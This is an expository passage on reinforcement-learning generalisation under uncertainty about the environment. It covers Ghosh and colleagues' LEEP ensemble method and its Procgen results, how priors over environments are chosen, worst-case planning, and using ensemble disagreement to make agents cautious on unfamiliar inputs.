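Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment on a similar problem. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to assign it to one of ten categories. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times. The researchers trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and tested it on new ones.

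The agent either got a new picture right at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. It had learned the correct answer to every training picture, so training gave it no incentive to change a wrong guess. Two variants did as well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely.

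Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. An agent that keeps repeating its first guess loses an average of 2 points per picture. One that guesses at random after a mistake loses about 0.9, and one that eliminates wrong answers loses 0.5, even if it treats the other nine categories as equally likely.

An agent without memory can't rule out answers it has already tried, so it should randomise. Ghosh and colleagues show that, without discounting or a time limit, it should choose each category in proportion to the square root of its probability. If two categories have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it should choose them 75% and 25% of the time, which gives an average of 0.6 wrong guesses before the right one. Choosing them 90% and 10% of the time gives an average of 1.0, the same as choosing by coin toss.

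Randomness helps only where the agent is uncertain. For example, say a goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of a branching path with ten forks. An agent that picks a direction at random at the first fork and then keeps going the same way reaches the goal on half its attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the other nine forks, its success rate falls to 19%. Many training methods reward randomness everywhere, and Ghosh and colleagues show that this can be almost as bad as acting completely at random.

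### LEEP

An exact posterior over environments is out of reach for anything as complex as a video game. Ghosh and colleagues propose an approximation called LEEP, for "linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP". It works as follows:

1. Draw several new sets of levels from the training levels, with replacement, so that each set repeats some levels and leaves others out. With 200 levels, a set contains about 63% of them. Each set stands in for one environment from the posterior.
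2. Train a separate policy on each set, using a standard method called PPO. The main experiments use four policies.
3. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined policy described in the next step.
4. Combine the policies by giving each action the highest probability that any of them assigns to it, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

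The combined policy acts decisively where its component policies agree and randomises where they disagree. It has no memory, so it doesn't update on what happens during an episode. LEEP approximates the best response to uncertainty available to an agent that can't learn from its observations.

Taking the maximum keeps any action that at least one policy favours, which can be dangerous. If the designer resamples the ten nights, each sample has a 35% chance of containing no night with the tiger on the right. A policy trained on such a sample would open the right-hand door without listening. If one of four policies did this and the other three listened, the combined policy would open the door half the time, compared with a quarter of the time under a plain average. The penalty makes such a split less likely, but the maximum seems better suited to tasks where an agent can recover from a wrong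 move.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. They chose four games in which agents were known to do much worse on new levels than on their training levels. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP's did not.

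*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, a doctoral thesis (Rahme, 2022), reports test scores for variations of the method. Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 1 increased the score from 5.78 to 6.53 on Maze, from 3.3 to 3.73 on Heist, from 1.57 to 4.16 on BigFish and from 0.65 to 1.69 on Dodgeball. On Maze, using one policy gave a score of 5.11, and using eight gave 6.91.

An independent comparison is less favourable to LEEP. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) tested LEEP on all 16 games with its original code and settings, and it beat PPO on three. The last column below shows ExpGen, the paper's own method.

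| Game | PPO, new levels | LEEP, new levels | ExpGen, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |

Some of LEEP's low scores have little to do with generalisation. On Miner, it scored only 1.9 on its training levels, compared with 11.3 for PPO, so it had hardly learned the game. LEEP's design splits each run's 25 million steps among its policies, which may have limited its learning. Its gains on Maze and Heist do appear in both studies.

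ExpGen takes an action when most of its reward-seeking policies agree on it. When they don't agree, it switches for a while to a separate policy trained to visit as many different states as possible. Exploration carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking. On Maze, the exploring policy's score dropped by 1.7% between training levels and new ones, while the reward-seeking policy's dropped by 38.8%. ExpGen can therefore get out of unfamiliar situations by exploring, which LEEP can do only by moving at random. Neither method calculates the value of information, though, and Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploring is unsafe where one wrong action can cause a disaster. In the two-door example, the agent can explore safely by listening but not by opening a door.

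Memory without an ensemble was not enough in two experiments. In one by Rahme, a recurrent network learned to identify the current training level with over 99% accuracy, but a policy that received its output did no better than PPO on new levels. In the other, Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal it couldn't see. It succeeded in 85% of its training episodes, apparently by bumping into walls until it recognised the maze, but in new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. The agent used its observations to work out which maze it was in, but only among the 128 it already knew.

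### Where the prior over environments comes from

Proposition 5.1 takes $P(M)$ as given, so the dispute over whether evidence can support a prior arises again for priors over environments. The figure of 0.833 came from a designer who treated all of the keeper's possible frequencies as equally likely beforehand. A second designer, who is 99% sure beforehand that the keeper tosses a fair coin and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all frequencies, arrives at 0.529 after the same ten nights. Opening the right-hand door after one "left" is worth 6.25 for the first designer and −5.0 for the second.

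More data from the same keeper would bring the two designers' estimates closer. If the tiger was on the left on 900 of 1,000 nights, both would put the probability of left at about 0.9. But those nights sample only one keeper, so they may reveal little about a different keeper on duty at deployment. Similarly, an agent that trains for 25 million steps on 200 Procgen levels has plenty of data about each level but only 200 examples of what a level can be like.

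LEEP's prior comes from the resampling and from how the networks generalise from the levels they have seen, so the designer doesn't have to write one down. Every resampled set consists of training levels, so LEEP can represent uncertainty about how common each kind of level is, but it can't represent a kind that never came up in training. Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP a crude approximation with few samples from the posterior.

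Leaving a rare environment out of the prior can hide a large loss. In another proof from their paper, an action earns 1 in most environments and loses a large amount in the rest. If the rest have a probability of 1% and the loss is 100, always taking the action has a negative average return, even though it is the best policy in 99% of environments. A prior that omits the 1% makes this policy look optimal.

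Resampling also can't reveal a difference between training and deployment. If the designer replaces the ten nights with a simulator that puts the tiger on the left 90% of the time, a long enough training run leaves no doubt about the simulator's frequency, but it gives no information about whether the real keeper behaves like the simulator. An epistemic POMDP can include this uncertainty only if the designer puts environments with other frequencies into the prior and judges how likely they are.

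### Widening the training and keeping a memory

Suppose the designer thinks the deployed agent is equally likely to face the 90% keeper or someone who tosses a coin. The simplest remedy is to train on both in equal numbers, which puts the tiger on the left in 70% of training episodes. With a prior of 0.7, the agent follows the two-listen plan, which earns 2.975 points per episode on average in either case. If the original training was representative, the agent earns about 2.2 points less per episode than it would have with the plan for the 90% keeper, which would have earned 5.15. If the agent faces the coin-tosser, it earns about 7.2 points more, because the plan for the 90% keeper would have lost 4.25.

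The wider training set still gives the agent a fixed prior. It responds to sounds as before but learns nothing about who placed the tiger, since its memory starts afresh in each episode. For such an agent, a distribution over priors is no different from a single prior. If $F(f)$ is the designer's probability for each frequency $f$, the agent needs only the average:

$$P(\text{left}) = \sum_f F(f)\, f = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

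The distribution begins to matter when the same keeper stays on duty for several episodes and the agent keeps its memory. The designer can train for this by drawing a keeper, running many episodes with him, and only then clearing the memory. Each first sound from the left should then multiply the odds that he is the 90% keeper by 0.78/0.5, or 1.56, and each first sound from the right by 0.22/0.5, or 0.44. After ten first sounds, five from each side, the probability that he is the 90% keeper falls from 0.5 to 0.13.

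How quickly the agent changes its mind in response to evidence depends on the distribution its designer chose, which reflects the designer's opinion about keepers. If the 90% keeper had started at 99%, the same ten sounds would leave him at 94%, and he would need thirty evenly split sounds to fall to 26%.

Another option is to train on the 90% skew and let the deployed agent re-estimate the prior as it goes. If the tiger is on the left with frequency $f$, the share of first sounds from the left should be $0.15 + 0.7f$. If ten of the first twenty come from the left, the estimate is $f = 0.5$, with a standard error of about 0.16. The agent can then correct its odds and replan. This approach loses almost no reward if training was representative. If it wasn't, the agent will have lost about 85 points on average over those twenty episodes, when it could have gained about 60.

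Re-estimation still requires someone to decide how many episodes the agent should wait before it trusts the new estimate, even though the method seems to avoid the need for a prior over keepers. The method also assumes that the microphone works as it did in training, that the frequency stays the same between episodes, and that the agent's early mistakes are tolerable.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) distinguishes hidden states from hidden dynamics, such as an unannounced change in how the environment responds to actions, and notes that architectures with memory can in principle handle both. Its method is meant to work without knowing which kind of information is missing. In practice, training has to include enough variation for an agent to learn to use its memory, as the agent that memorised 128 mazes illustrates.

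### Worst-case values

A designer who can't say how likely each environment is can choose the plan that does best in the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; J_M(\pi)$$

The rule requires a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ but no probabilities over them. Robust and ambiguous POMDPs apply it to partially observable problems, using a set of possible transition or observation functions instead of a single model.

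If the set contains every keeper whose frequency for the left door is between 50% and 90%, the rule selects the two-listen plan. This plan earns 2.975 with every keeper in the set, and no plan earns more with a keeper who tosses a coin. Caution here leads to the same choice as widening the training set, and loses the same 2.2 points if training was representative.

Suppose the designer adds the possibility that the microphone produces only noise. In that case the two-listen plan would lose 24.5 points on average, so the rule selects leaving at once, which scores 0. It would do so even if the designer thought the chance of a faulty microphone was one in a million, because the minimum doesn't depend on how likely each possibility is. Since the agent leaves without listening, it never hears anything that could change its choice.

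| Approach | Average return per episode with the 90% keeper | Average return per episode with the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the 90% skew | 5.15 | −4.25 |
| Train on both, clear the memory each episode | 2.975 | 2.975 |
| Train on both, keep the memory | 2.975 at first, rising towards 5.15 | about 2.975 |
| Train on the 90% skew, re-estimate the prior | about 5.15 | −4.25 at first, rising towards 2.975 |
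| Worst case over keepers from 50% to 90% | 2.975 | 2.975 |
| Worst case, noisy microphone included | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case agent can still respond to evidence if it updates every prior in its set. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as learning that reduces ambiguity, which is uncertainty without known probabilities, to risk, which is uncertainty with them. In the two-door example, the values based on priors of 0.5 and 0.9 converge as the gap between the counts grows, so the choice of prior matters less.

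But an agent that recalculates its worst case after every sound may abandon a good plan. Suppose its priors run from 0.1 to 0.9. At the start, the two-listen plan has the best worst case, 2.975. After two "left"s, opening the right-hand door is worth −14.1 under the prior of 0.1, so the agent leaves. By symmetry, it also leaves after two "right"s. It therefore leaves whatever it hears, and loses two points for listening. The designer has to decide whether the agent should keep to its first plan or foresee its later caution and leave at once.

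A single pessimistic prior cannot reproduce worst-case evaluation, as Grau-Moya and colleagues explain using Daniel Ellsberg's experiments on human choices. People tend to prefer an urn with known contents to one with unknown contents. A belief that the unknown urn holds few winning marbles could explain this preference. But if the experimenter then swaps the winning and losing colours, the same belief should make people switch urns, and they keep choosing the known one. A worst-case agent at the two doors behaves similarly. It judges each door as if the tiger were more likely to be there, and no single probability is pessimistic about both doors. Its values are therefore not an expectation relative to any one belief.

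Designers can also build caution into training. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* notes that selecting unfavourable dynamics during training can make agents more robust. Grau-Moya and colleagues do something similar to make agents averse to risk, by making outcomes more frequent in training if the agent's own value estimates rate them badly. The new frequency of outcome $o$ is proportional to

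$$T(o \mid a)\; e^{\beta V(o)}$$

where $T(o \mid a)$ is its true probability after action $a$, $V(o)$ is its estimated value and $\beta$ is negative. After two "left"s, a $\beta$ of −0.01 would raise the frequency of finding the tiger behind the right-hand door from 3.0% to 8.6%, and the critic would value opening that door at 0.6 instead of 6.68. This agent still responds to the sounds, but its values rest on frequencies that the designer has deliberately made too gloomy.

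### Learning how to treat the unfamiliar

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tried to teach agents to recognise when they lack knowledge. Their agents chose between two urns of ten marbles. The researchers first trained an ensemble of 20 value networks on urns with white, green and red marbles, worth 0, 1 and −1. A further network, the meta-policy, chose the urn. It received the average and spread of the ensemble's value estimates, but not the urns themselves. It trained on urns that also held blue marbles, which were new to the ensemble, so it could learn what tended to happen when the 20 networks' estimates differed.

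The test used yellow marbles, which neither the ensemble nor the meta-policy had been trained on. The more yellow marbles an urn held, the more the ensemble's estimates varied. The agent tended to avoid urns with yellow marbles in favour of a sure 0 if blue marbles had been worth a negative amount in training, and to choose them if blue marbles had been worth a positive amount.

On familiar urns the networks should agree and the meta-policy should follow them, so this caution reduces performance little when training was representative, though training 21 networks takes extra compute. Unlike a worst-case rule, the caution also varies with how unfamiliar the urn is. But the agent's attitude to yellow marbles still comes from a learned frequency, because it inferred from blue marbles what unfamiliar marbles are worth. Its caution reflects evidence if the blue marbles were a fair sample of the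 new things it will meet, but reflects the designer's wishes if the designer chose their value to make it careful. Nguyen and colleagues' transformers also depended on past frequencies, since they learned from training how far to trust a description of their task.

Ensemble disagreement also fails to detect a prior shift. When the keeper starts tossing a coin, the deployed agent hears the same two sounds as in training. Twenty networks trained on the 90% skew would all assign a value of about 7.88 to opening the right-hand door after one "left", and their agreement would suggest that nothing had changed.

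The designer could instead train the members on different frequencies, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. Their values for that door would differ widely after one "left", but only by about a point if the agent could keep listening until "left" led by four. The disagreement would then show how much the choice still depended on the prior, and a meta-policy could learn to keep listening until the disagreement was small. The designer would still have to choose the three frequencies.
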